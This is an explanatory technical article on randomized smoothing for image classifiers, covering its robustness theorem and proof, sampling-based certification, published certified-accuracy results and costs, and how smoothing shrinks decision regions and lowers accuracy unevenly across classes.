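# Randomized smoothing for neural networks: robustness certificates, shrinking decision regions and uneven accuracy across classes

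## What is randomized smoothing, and what problem does it address?

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier provably insensitive to small changes in its input. It runs an ordinary neural network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the class that comes up most often. When one class wins the vote clearly enough, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer. The theorem assumes nothing about the network's internals, so it applies to networks that are too large to analyse directly. However, the vote also moves the boundaries between classes, and some classes can lose far more accuracy than others.

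### Adversarial examples and the distance between images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier err. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the usual formal definition. For a classifier f, an input x and a small distance r, a changed input x′ is adversarial if it lies within distance r of x and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The paper reproduces a well-known example in which noise too faint for a person to see changes a network's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon".

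Two groups, one including Battista Biggio and the other Christian Szegedy, described this weakness independently in 2013 and 2014. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. So a network can do well on randomly disturbed images and still fail on one that was disturbed on purpose.

"Small" needs a yardstick, and randomized smoothing mostly uses the ℓ2 distance. A colour image is a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, measures 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, which makes d = 3072 numbers. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists:

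‖x − x′‖₂ = √[(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (x_d − x′_d)²]

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) show what an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 allows on the 0–255 brightness scale. A change of this size could alter one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Spread evenly over all 3072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, it would move each by less than 5 brightness levels. A limit on ℓ2 distance leaves out many realistic attacks. For instance, a sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a great deal and can easily exceed any radius that smoothing certifies.

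### Surviving attacks versus having a proof

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks tried against it. The most successful is adversarial training, which searches for adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The search is only approximate, so a stronger one may later find examples it missed, as has often happened. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) note in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* that attacks broke most early defences soon after they were published, including a prominent one based on distillation, which trains one network to imitate another.

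A certified defence returns the classifier's answer with a certified radius and a proof that no attack within that radius, including any developed in the future, can change the answer.

The proof shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier can receive a certificate for a confidently wrong answer. The standard score, certified accuracy at radius r, therefore measures both correctness and stability. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Brau and colleagues also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A simple linear classifier is trivial to certify, because the distance to its boundary has a closed formula, but that distance may be tiny.

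### Why proofs about large networks are hard

The direct approach is to take the trained network as it stands and prove that no adversarial example exists within distance r. Most image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit therefore has two modes, and with the modes fixed the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reluplex* that a naive checker may have to split a network of n units into 2ⁿ cases, one for each combination of modes. For 300 units, that is about 10⁹⁰ cases. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every instance. Their solver handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 units each by ruling out most combinations early.

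Verifiers have improved a lot since then, but not enough. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The competition's networks for CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Its vision-transformer benchmark used models deliberately cut down to about 70,000 parameters, and covered only changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value. The extended track included one network with 138 million parameters, though some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel.

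A less computationally demanding approach computes an outer bound on what each layer can output when the input is perturbed, rather than the exact set of outputs, and passes that bound to the next layer. The bounds become looser with depth. If the final bound excludes every other class, the proof is valid. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, since the network may still be robust.

The simplest version uses Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the product of these constants over all layers bounds how much the whole network can stretch it. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, this bound is 2²⁰, or about a million, even if no real perturbation is stretched by the maximum at every layer. The provable radius is proportional to the winning class's lead in score divided by the bound,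 so it shrinks to almost nothing. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported that no method of this kind had worked on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

Designers can now build a network entirely from layers that never stretch distances, which keeps the product of the layers' stretch factors at 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet test images at ℓ2 radius 1, with 41% accuracy on unperturbed images. Their proofs are deterministic and need only one pass through the network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify about 37% at the same radius, with 57% accuracy on unperturbed images. Smoothing also works with any existing architecture. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) treats these two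 approaches as the current leaders for ℓ2 perturbations, which seems right.

### The smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing provides proofs about a new classifier built on top of the original network, not about the network itself. The original network is called the base classifier, f. The decision region of a class c is the set of all inputs that f classifies as c. Together, these regions divide up the whole space of possible images, the vast majority of which don't depict anything recognizable.

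The smoothed classifier, g, gives the class that f is most likely to return when someone adds Gaussian noise to the input:

g(x) = argmax over c of P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here ε is a list of d independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the smoothing noise level. Geometrically, the noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and g returns the class whose decision region under f contains the largest share of the cloud. If f classifies 70% of the noisy copies as "cat" and 30% as "dog", then g(x) is "cat", even if f classifies the clean image as "dog".

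A small shift in x moves the cloud only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote shares change little, however jagged the boundaries of f are. The guarantee follows from this. The certified radius grows with both σ and the winning class's share of the vote.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate them by sampling. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability, not with certainty. Sampling is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, still list the tens of thousands of passes through the network per input as a main obstacle to using the method.

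### How far the noise reaches

In two dimensions, Gaussian noise is densest at its centre and most samples land nearby. In thousands of dimensions, the density is still highest at the centre, but almost no samples land near it. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d independent terms, one per dimension, that average σ² each, so it averages dσ². Because d is large, the sum stays close to its average in relative terms, so the length is close to σ√d.

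Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, a distance of about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9. This distance typically varies by only about σ/√2, or 0.18, so practically every noisy copy is between 13.3 and 14.4 from the original. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calls this the "thin shell" phenomenon, and *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) illustrates the same concentration for ImageNet. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so the shell has a radius of about 194 at σ = 0.5.

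The certified perturbations are far smaller than the noise. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) puts the practical ceiling at roughly 4σ, which is 1.0 in the CIFAR-10 case. The noise is spread across 3072 directions, so its standard deviation along any single direction, including the attacker's, is only σ. Cohen and colleagues suggest picturing the large noise as "drowning out" the small adversarial change, which is helpful but a bit misleading. A perturbation of length 0.25 is tiny next to the noise's typical length of 13.9, but it shifts the cloud of noisy inputs by a full standard deviation in its own direction. This is why certified radii are small multiples of σ and do not grow with √d.

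Adding noise that moves images this far has two consequences. First, every vote comes from applying f to an image unlike anything in an ordinary training set, and a network trained only on clean photographs may classify such images poorly. Second, the smoothed prediction at x depends on the decision regions about 14 units away and hardly at all on those immediately around x. A class that occupies a compact region can therefore lose the vote to neighbouring classes even at points well inside that region, so the region shrinks under smoothing.

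### Where the method came from

Researchers used a vote over noisy copies as a defence before there was a proof that it guaranteed robustness. Cohen and colleagues credit two groups with similar heuristics, without guarantees, in 2017 and 2018.

Lecuyer and colleagues supplied the first such guarantee in February 2018, using differential privacy. Differential privacy requires a computation on a database to include enough randomness that changing one person's record barely changes the distribution of results. They treated an image as a database and its pixels as records, so that the same inequalities limit how much a small change to the pixels can shift the network's average output. Their system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work at ImageNet scale. It certified 60% accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. They also found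 that certified accuracy was close to zero unless the network was trained with noise.

Later that year, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) obtained larger radii from the same votes by replacing the privacy inequalities with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They also trained the network to give similar answers on clean and noisy versions of an image.

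Both guarantees still gave smaller radii than necessary. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone. They dropped the privacy framing, introduced the name "randomized smoothing", and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. They trained their base classifiers on images with Gaussian noise at the same level σ used for prediction, which became standard practice.

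### Accuracy class by class

All of these results are averages over a whole test set, which can hide large differences between classes. If a classifier gets nine classes right 80% of the time and the tenth only 20% of the time, its overall accuracy is still 74%. Class-wise accuracy is accuracy computed separately on the test inputs of each class. The class gap is the highest class-wise accuracy minus the lowest, which is 60 points in this example.

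In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers on each class. When the noise level rose from 0.12 to 1.00, accuracy on cats fell 45 points, from 67% to 22%, while the highest accuracy on any class fell 24 points, from 92% (automobiles) to 68% (ships). Heavier noise lowers accuracy on every class, but that explains only part of the drop on cats. The base classifiers were trained on noisy images, as is usual, but this did not prevent the gap.

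Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the disparity to shrinking decision regions, and they argue that training on noisy images does not necessarily remove it because such training has a different objective. Judging these claims requires knowing how a count of noisy votes becomes a guarantee, why voting would shrink a region, and whether a theory about idealised shapes describes the regions of trained networks. It also requires knowing how large class gaps get in practice and how much noisy training reduces them. Where a gap remains, the question is whether a different training objective, a noise level that varies from input to input, or a denoiser in front of the network can close it without giving up the guarantee.

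## How do noisy votes become a guarantee?

A small change to an image can take only a limited number of votes from the winning class, because the original and changed images produce overlapping sets of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues calculated the exact maximum loss, which gives the distance an attacker must move the image before the winning class can lose its lead.

### The theorem

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy of x to the winning class A, and let p_B be the same probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then returns A at every input closer to x than

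R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. As the probability approaches 1, Φ⁻¹ grows without limit, but slowly.

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This version is also safe with more classes, because the runner-up cannot get more than 1 − p_A. With σ = 0.5, R is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16 if A gets 99% of the votes, about 0.5 if A gets 84%, and zero if A gets 50%.

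The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, though the radius is smaller. This matters in practice because sampling provides only bounds.

### Proof for two classes

Suppose A wins a share p > 1/2 of the votes at x, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ of length ‖δ‖. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian cloud centred on x + δ. The smoothed classifier still returns A if more than half of this cloud lies in A's decision region under f.

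Start by comparing the two clouds. At any point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one is

exp( [δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2] / σ² )

The term δᵀ(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack, so the ratio depends only on position along that direction and does not depend on the other 3,071 directions of a CIFAR-10 image. The ratio is high for points ahead of x in the attack direction and low for points behind it.

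Next, find the worst base classifier. The vote reveals only one thing about f, which is that its A region contains a share p of the original cloud. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) describe the task as finding the least robust classifier among all those that would produce the same vote. Its A region should contain points that count for a lot in the original cloud and for little in the shifted one, which means the points with the lowest density ratio. These are the points furthest back from the attack. Together they form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, here one perpendicular to δ:

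δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p)

No other region with the same share of the original cloud gives A a smaller share of the shifted cloud than this half-space does. Any other such region must leave out part of the half-space and replace it with a part beyond the boundary that has equal weight in the original cloud. Every point beyond the boundary has a higher density ratio than every point behind it, so the swap can only increase A's share of the shifted cloud. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 to find the most powerful test between two statistical hypotheses.

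The rest is arithmetic in one dimension. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and the attack moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to it. So A's share of the shifted cloud is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This exceeds one half as long as the expression in brackets is positive, that is, as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the example with σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the votes. A perturbation of length 1.0 leaves at least 63%, and at 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to one half.

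With more than two classes, the worst case has A filling a half-space that extends away from the direction of the attack δ, and the runner-up filling another that extends along it. The attack lowers A's share of the noisy votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The shares are equal exactly when ‖δ‖ = R.

The proof needs no assumption about the network because it covers the worst function that could have produced the votes. Depth, architecture and training method affect the size of p_A but do not appear in the proof. Cohen and colleagues also point to a more general result, which two other groups published shortly afterwards. For any function h with values between 0 and 1, averaging h over the noise and applying Φ⁻¹ to the average gives a function that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The theorem therefore extends from the hard vote, which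 counts the top class on each noisy copy, to the soft average of the network's class probabilities.

### How tight is the radius?

Nobody can derive a radius larger than R from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the half-space classifier from the proof gives exactly the observed votes at x but a different answer at x + δ. A method that certifies a larger radius therefore needs more information about the network. With σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, R is about 1.16. The earlier formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives about 0.28, and the bound by Li and colleagues lies in between.

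However, a particular smoothed classifier can be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. The certificate is exact for a linear base classifier with two classes, since its boundary really is flat. Smoothing then changes no prediction, and R equals the true distance to the boundary.

With other shapes, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Take an input that is a single number, set σ = 1, and let the base classifier return B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. At the point 0, A gets 54% of the votes, so the theorem certifies a radius of just 0.1. But A's share of the votes is lowest at 0, because a Gaussian puts the most weight on an interval of fixed width when it is centred on that interval. A therefore wins the vote everywhere, and the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to prove that the certified radius can be arbitrarily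 small even when the true one is infinite. It is also an extreme case of shrinkage, because smoothing removes the B region entirely.

### From a finite number of votes to a certificate

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling. They use one procedure to predict a class and another, which takes much more computation, to certify a radius.

The prediction procedure classifies n noisy copies of the input and compares the two leading classes. It abstains if a fair coin could easily have produced the winner's lead. With 100 votes split between two classes and a permitted failure probability α of 0.001, the winner needs at least 67. The procedure returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because the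 smoothed classifier was wrong on most of the images that the extra votes settled. A prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds.

The certification procedure has four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Classify a large number of fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for the guessed class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability.
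4. If the bound exceeds one half, put it into σΦ⁻¹(p) and return the class with this radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The two samples have to be separate because the confidence bound in step 3 is valid for a class chosen without looking at the votes used to compute it. The class that comes first in a sample often owes part of its lead to chance, so its share of that sample tends to overstate its true probability. If the guess in step 1 is wrong, the class's true probability is at most one half, and the procedure will almost always abstain.

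The standard choice in step 3 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the lowest probability at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, has at least an α chance of occurring. Suppose again that σ = 0.5 and that 99% of the votes go to A. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.989 and the certified radius about 1.145, a little below the ideal 1.163. With 990 out of 1,000, the bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99. The smaller sample gives a smaller radius, but the guarantee is equally reliable.

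The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, it either abstains or returns a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer is constant. With α = 0.001, each run has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning a false certificate.

The procedure can certify less than the full theorem allows because it uses 1 − p_A as its bound on the runner-up. If A gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 5%, the full theorem yields a radius of 0.76σ, but the procedure abstains because A has no majority. Cohen and colleagues accepted this loss because they found that the votes A does not get usually go to a single other class.

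An attacker who cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer may still be able to make the prediction procedure abstain most of the time. Inside the certified radius, the winning class keeps its majority, but the margin may be too small for the sampled votes to confirm.

### Why 100,000 unanimous votes are still not enough

Suppose every noisy copy gets the same class. If the true probability of that class were p, n unanimous votes would occur with probability pⁿ. The sample cannot rule out any p with pⁿ > α, so the lower confidence bound on p is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, this gives the following limits.

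| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. The number of votes would limit the certified radius even for a base classifier that returned the same class for every input, whose true radius is infinite.

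This is why plots of certified accuracy against radius slope down gradually and then suddenly drop to zero. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) traces the drop to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is looser than necessary when p_A is close to 1. Voráček replaces it with a version that uses a random number between 0 and 1, and proves that no other valid bound is tighter. For unanimous votes, though, the gain is usually slight. If the random number is 0.5, the limit at 100,000 votes rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

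The practical way to certify large radii is to use more noise. With 100,000 votes, the largest possible radius is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.91 at σ = 0.5 and 3.81 at σ = 1. But more noise also makes images harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.12 was right on 83% of unperturbed test images but certified none at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.00, its accuracy fell to 47%, but it certified 34% of images at radius 0.5 and 14% at radius 1.5.

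Higher resolution eases this trade-off. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise. So if a classifier works on small images at noise level σ, it also works at 2σ on images with twice the width and height, provided they are averaged down first, and its certified radii double.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at radius 0 and can only fall as the radius grows.

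Published certified accuracies are, strictly speaking, approximate, because each certificate has a small chance of being false. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns these figures into lower bounds. For 500 images and α = 0.001, it lowers a certified accuracy of 49% to about 48%. The sampling error from testing on 500 images is larger, at roughly two percentage points in either direction.

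Average certified radius condenses the whole curve into one number. It is the mean certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified ones as zero:

average certified radius = (1/N) × Σ R(xᵢ) × 1[the smoothed classifier is correct on xᵢ]

Here N is the number of test images, and the last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. It gives a lot of weight to images that are already easy, since raising p_A from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.25σ to an image's radius, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ. This matters when a training method is designed to maximize the average.

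The table shows Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet results, using the best of their three noise levels (0.25, 0.50 and 1.00) for each radius.

| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unperturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 29% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 15% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The paper's summary table lists σ = 0.50 for radius 2.0, which must be a mistake. The largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.91, and the detailed results show 0% certified accuracy at 2.0.

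These classifiers used ResNet-50, a standard image network. The 12% certified at radius 3.0 is far above the 0.1% that random guessing among 1,000 classes would get right. No single classifier achieves all the figures in the second and third columns. For example, someone who wants certificates at radius 2.0 has to accept 44% accuracy on ordinary images.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Both columns have improved a lot since then. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) first trained a network to form similar internal representations of the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then trained it to classify noisy images. Their largest model certified 64.0% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, 51.2% at 1.0, 40.0% at 1.5, 32.6% at 2.0 and 25.0% at 2.5.

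Later that year, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) reported even higher figures in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove most of the noise, and trained the classifier on images it had denoised badly. Certified accuracy was 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0, 56% at 1.5, 40% at 2.0, 38% at 2.5 and 29% at 3.0. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 79% for the first three radii and 68% for the other three.

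Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 37% to 64% in six years, and at radius 3.0 it more than doubled. But I would not draw strong conclusions from the exact size of the lead over Lei and colleagues.

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the sampling error is about five percentage points. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. The diffusion-based method that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022 scores 54% at radius 1.0 in one paper's comparison and 41% in the other's. Larger networks account for part of the progress since 2019. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters followed by a classifier with 87 million.

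The gains on CIFAR-10 are similar. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, up from 22% in 2019. Deterministic certificates are improving too. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-based networks.

### What the votes cost

Certifying one ImageNet image takes 110 seconds on a graphics processor of the kind Cohen and colleagues used, so 500 images take about 15 hours. All 50,000 validation images would take about 64 days, which is why nearly everyone reports results on a small subset.

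Lei and colleagues timed several methods on the same, newer processor. DensePure, the slowest, removes the noise in several steps and repeats this five times for each noisy copy.

| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, as in 2019 | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 37.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, one step | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 41.4% | 21.2% |
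| DensePure | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 38.4% | 18.4% |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller model | 10,000 | 6 s | 45.2% | 27.0% |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller model | 100,000 | 53 s | 45.6% | 28.0% |
| Lei and colleagues, larger model | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Using a tenth of the usual 100,000 votes lowered the smaller model's certified accuracy by at most one percentage point at these radii. The full 100,000 are therefore mostly unnecessary, except for radii close to the limit.

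The number of votes can be cut much further if the question is only whether an image is robust at one radius chosen in advance. With σ = 1, certifying radius 0.5 requires showing that p_A is above Φ(0.5), or 69%. Nineteen unanimous votes are enough to show this. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) therefore starts with a small sample and moves to a much larger one only if the result is unclear. Each stage uses up part of the permitted failure probability, because each check is another chance to certify an image wrongly by luck.

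Voráček's method can check after every vote. It works like a series of bets on the next vote, at odds that would be fair if p_A were exactly at the threshold. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long one plays. If the winnings reach that level, the procedure can rule out the threshold value with a failure probability of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 531 votes at radius 0.5 and about 2,150 at radii 1.25 and 2. The staged approach needed 1,976, 3,593 and 4,623 at the same three radii. The guarantee is as strong as the usual one, but the method only tests whether robustness holds at one radius and does not measure how far it extends.

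Other methods save more computation by weakening the guarantee. Lin and colleagues replace most of the passes through the network with a calculation that approximates the network as linear near the image, so their radius depends on how good that approximation is.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that needs less computation, such as checking whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled images, so that on average at most a fraction α of future inputs pass the test even though an attacker has changed their prediction. On ImageNet, at the small radius of 0.14 and with α = 0.05, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 passes each. The faster test approved 56% with 51 passes each, 50 of them to choose the class. Running the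 full certificate on the images that failed the test raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 passes.

This guarantee holds on average over inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it does not hold for any particular input or class. That is a serious limitation if robustness is uneven across classes. With ten equally common classes, an overall false approval rate of 5% could mean that half the images of one class are falsely approved and none in the other nine. An ordinary smoothing certificate avoids this problem because its failure probability of 0.001 applies to each image separately.

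## Why does smoothing shrink some decision regions?

The smoothed classifier's boundary between two classes runs through the points where the two classes tie in the vote. It matches the base classifier's boundary only if noise added to each point on that boundary is equally likely to land on either side, which depends on the shape of the regions.

### Flat and curved boundaries

Smoothing does not move a flat boundary between two classes, whatever the noise level. Gaussian noise is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one, so if x lies exactly on the boundary, half its noisy copies land on each side and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues prove this for any linear classifier with two classes.

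Now suppose class A occupies a convex region other than a half-space. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a ball does. At any point on the region's edge, a plane can touch the region and leave all of it on one side. Half the noise lands beyond the plane and so misses A. Some of the other half also misses A, because the region doesn't fill its side of the plane. A therefore gets less than half the votes at its edge, and the same argument applies to every point outside it. With two classes, smoothing shrinks every such region, whatever the noise level.

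The other class gains the points that A loses. If a region has both bulges and dents, a small amount of noise makes the bulges recede and the dents fill in.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, reach the same conclusion with a formula from reliability engineering. For a point at distance βσ from the boundary, it approximates the share of noise that crosses to the other class as

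Φ(−β) × the product over i of 1/√(1 + βκᵢ)

The first factor is the share of noisy samples that would cross a flat boundary. Each κᵢ is the boundary's curvature in one direction, and it is negative where the boundary bends around the point. Negative values increase the share that crosses, so a point inside the region can lose the vote. The formula gets the direction of this effect right, but it is designed for points far from the boundary. At the boundary itself, where β = 0, it gives exactly one half regardless of curvature, which is wrong for a ball, so it can't reliably estimate how far the boundary moves.

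In one dimension, a boundary is a single point and cannot curve, but an interval still shrinks because some of the noise overshoots its far end. An interval from −R to R disappears when σ exceeds 1.48R. The interval from −0.61 to 0.61 in the earlier example had vanished at σ = 1 because its limit was about σ = 0.90.

### How far a ball shrinks

Suppose class A fills a ball of radius R in d dimensions, and a second class fills everything outside it. Let x be at distance r from the centre. Measured from the centre, the squared distance of a noisy copy is

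‖x + ε‖² = r² + 2xᵀε + ‖ε‖²

The middle term averages zero, because noise is as likely to point towards the centre as away from it. The last term is close to its average, dσ². So the noise moves a typical copy from distance r to about √(r² + dσ²), as in Pythagoras' theorem with the noise at right angles to x. About half the copies remain inside the ball when this distance equals R, which gives the radius of the smoothed region:

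R_σ ≈ √(R² − dσ²)

With R = 1, d = 50 and σ = 0.1, dσ² is 0.5 and the new radius is about 0.71. The region loses less than a third of its radius, but because it is 50-dimensional, it keeps less than a ten-millionth of its volume.

The region disappears when σ reaches about R/√d, the vanishing noise level, which is about R/55 for CIFAR-10 images (d = 3072). A ball of radius 10 would shrink to about 7.5 at σ = 0.12 and disappear at σ = 0.18. At σ = 0.25, only balls with a radius of more than 13.9, the typical length of the noise, would remain.

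A ball can therefore be large compared with any adversarial perturbation and still disappear under smoothing. At the ball's centre, the base classifier returns A for every perturbation shorter than 10. But at σ = 0.25, almost all noisy copies of the centre land outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier returns the other class.

When a class's region shrinks, the loss of accuracy depends on where the class's test images lie as well as on how much volume the region loses. A slight contraction may misclassify many images if they lie near the edge, while a region whose test images all lie near its centre can lose nearly all its volume and still contain them.

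### The connection to mean curvature

Mathematicians studied the same operation long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In 1992 Barry Merriman, James Bence and Stanley Osher proposed a way to simulate moving boundaries, such as those between crystal grains in a metal. Their method blurs each region with a Gaussian, assigns every point to the region with the highest blurred value there, and repeats.

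Laux and Otto (2016), in *Convergence of the thresholding scheme for multi-phase mean-curvature flow*, analyse the thresholding scheme for many regions. If all pairs of regions have the same surface tension, one step of the scheme is exactly the smoothed classifier's rule, because the blurred value of a region at x is the probability that x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² lands in that region.

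As the steps become smaller, the repeated process approaches motion by mean curvature, in which each piece of boundary moves inward at a speed proportional to its curvature. *A simplified threshold dynamics algorithm for isotropic surface energies* (2018) describes this motion as gradient descent on the perimeter, meaning that boundaries move to reduce their total area as fast as possible.

In Laux and Otto's units, the speed is half the sum of the curvatures in the d − 1 directions along the surface. One round of smoothing lasts for a time σ², so for small σ the boundary moves inward by about

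(σ²/2) × (κ₁ + … + κ_(d−1))

Curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the region. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R in every direction, so it moves inward by about (d − 1)σ²/(2R). If the sphere keeps shrinking this way for the full time σ², its radius becomes √(R² − (d − 1)σ²), almost the same as the Pythagorean estimate. In the 50-dimensional example, this formula gives 0.714, and the exact value is 0.713.

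The sum also shows why dimension matters so much. A sphere of radius 10 curves only slightly in any one direction, but in the space of CIFAR-10 images it curves in 3,071 directions, and the effects of these small curvatures add up.

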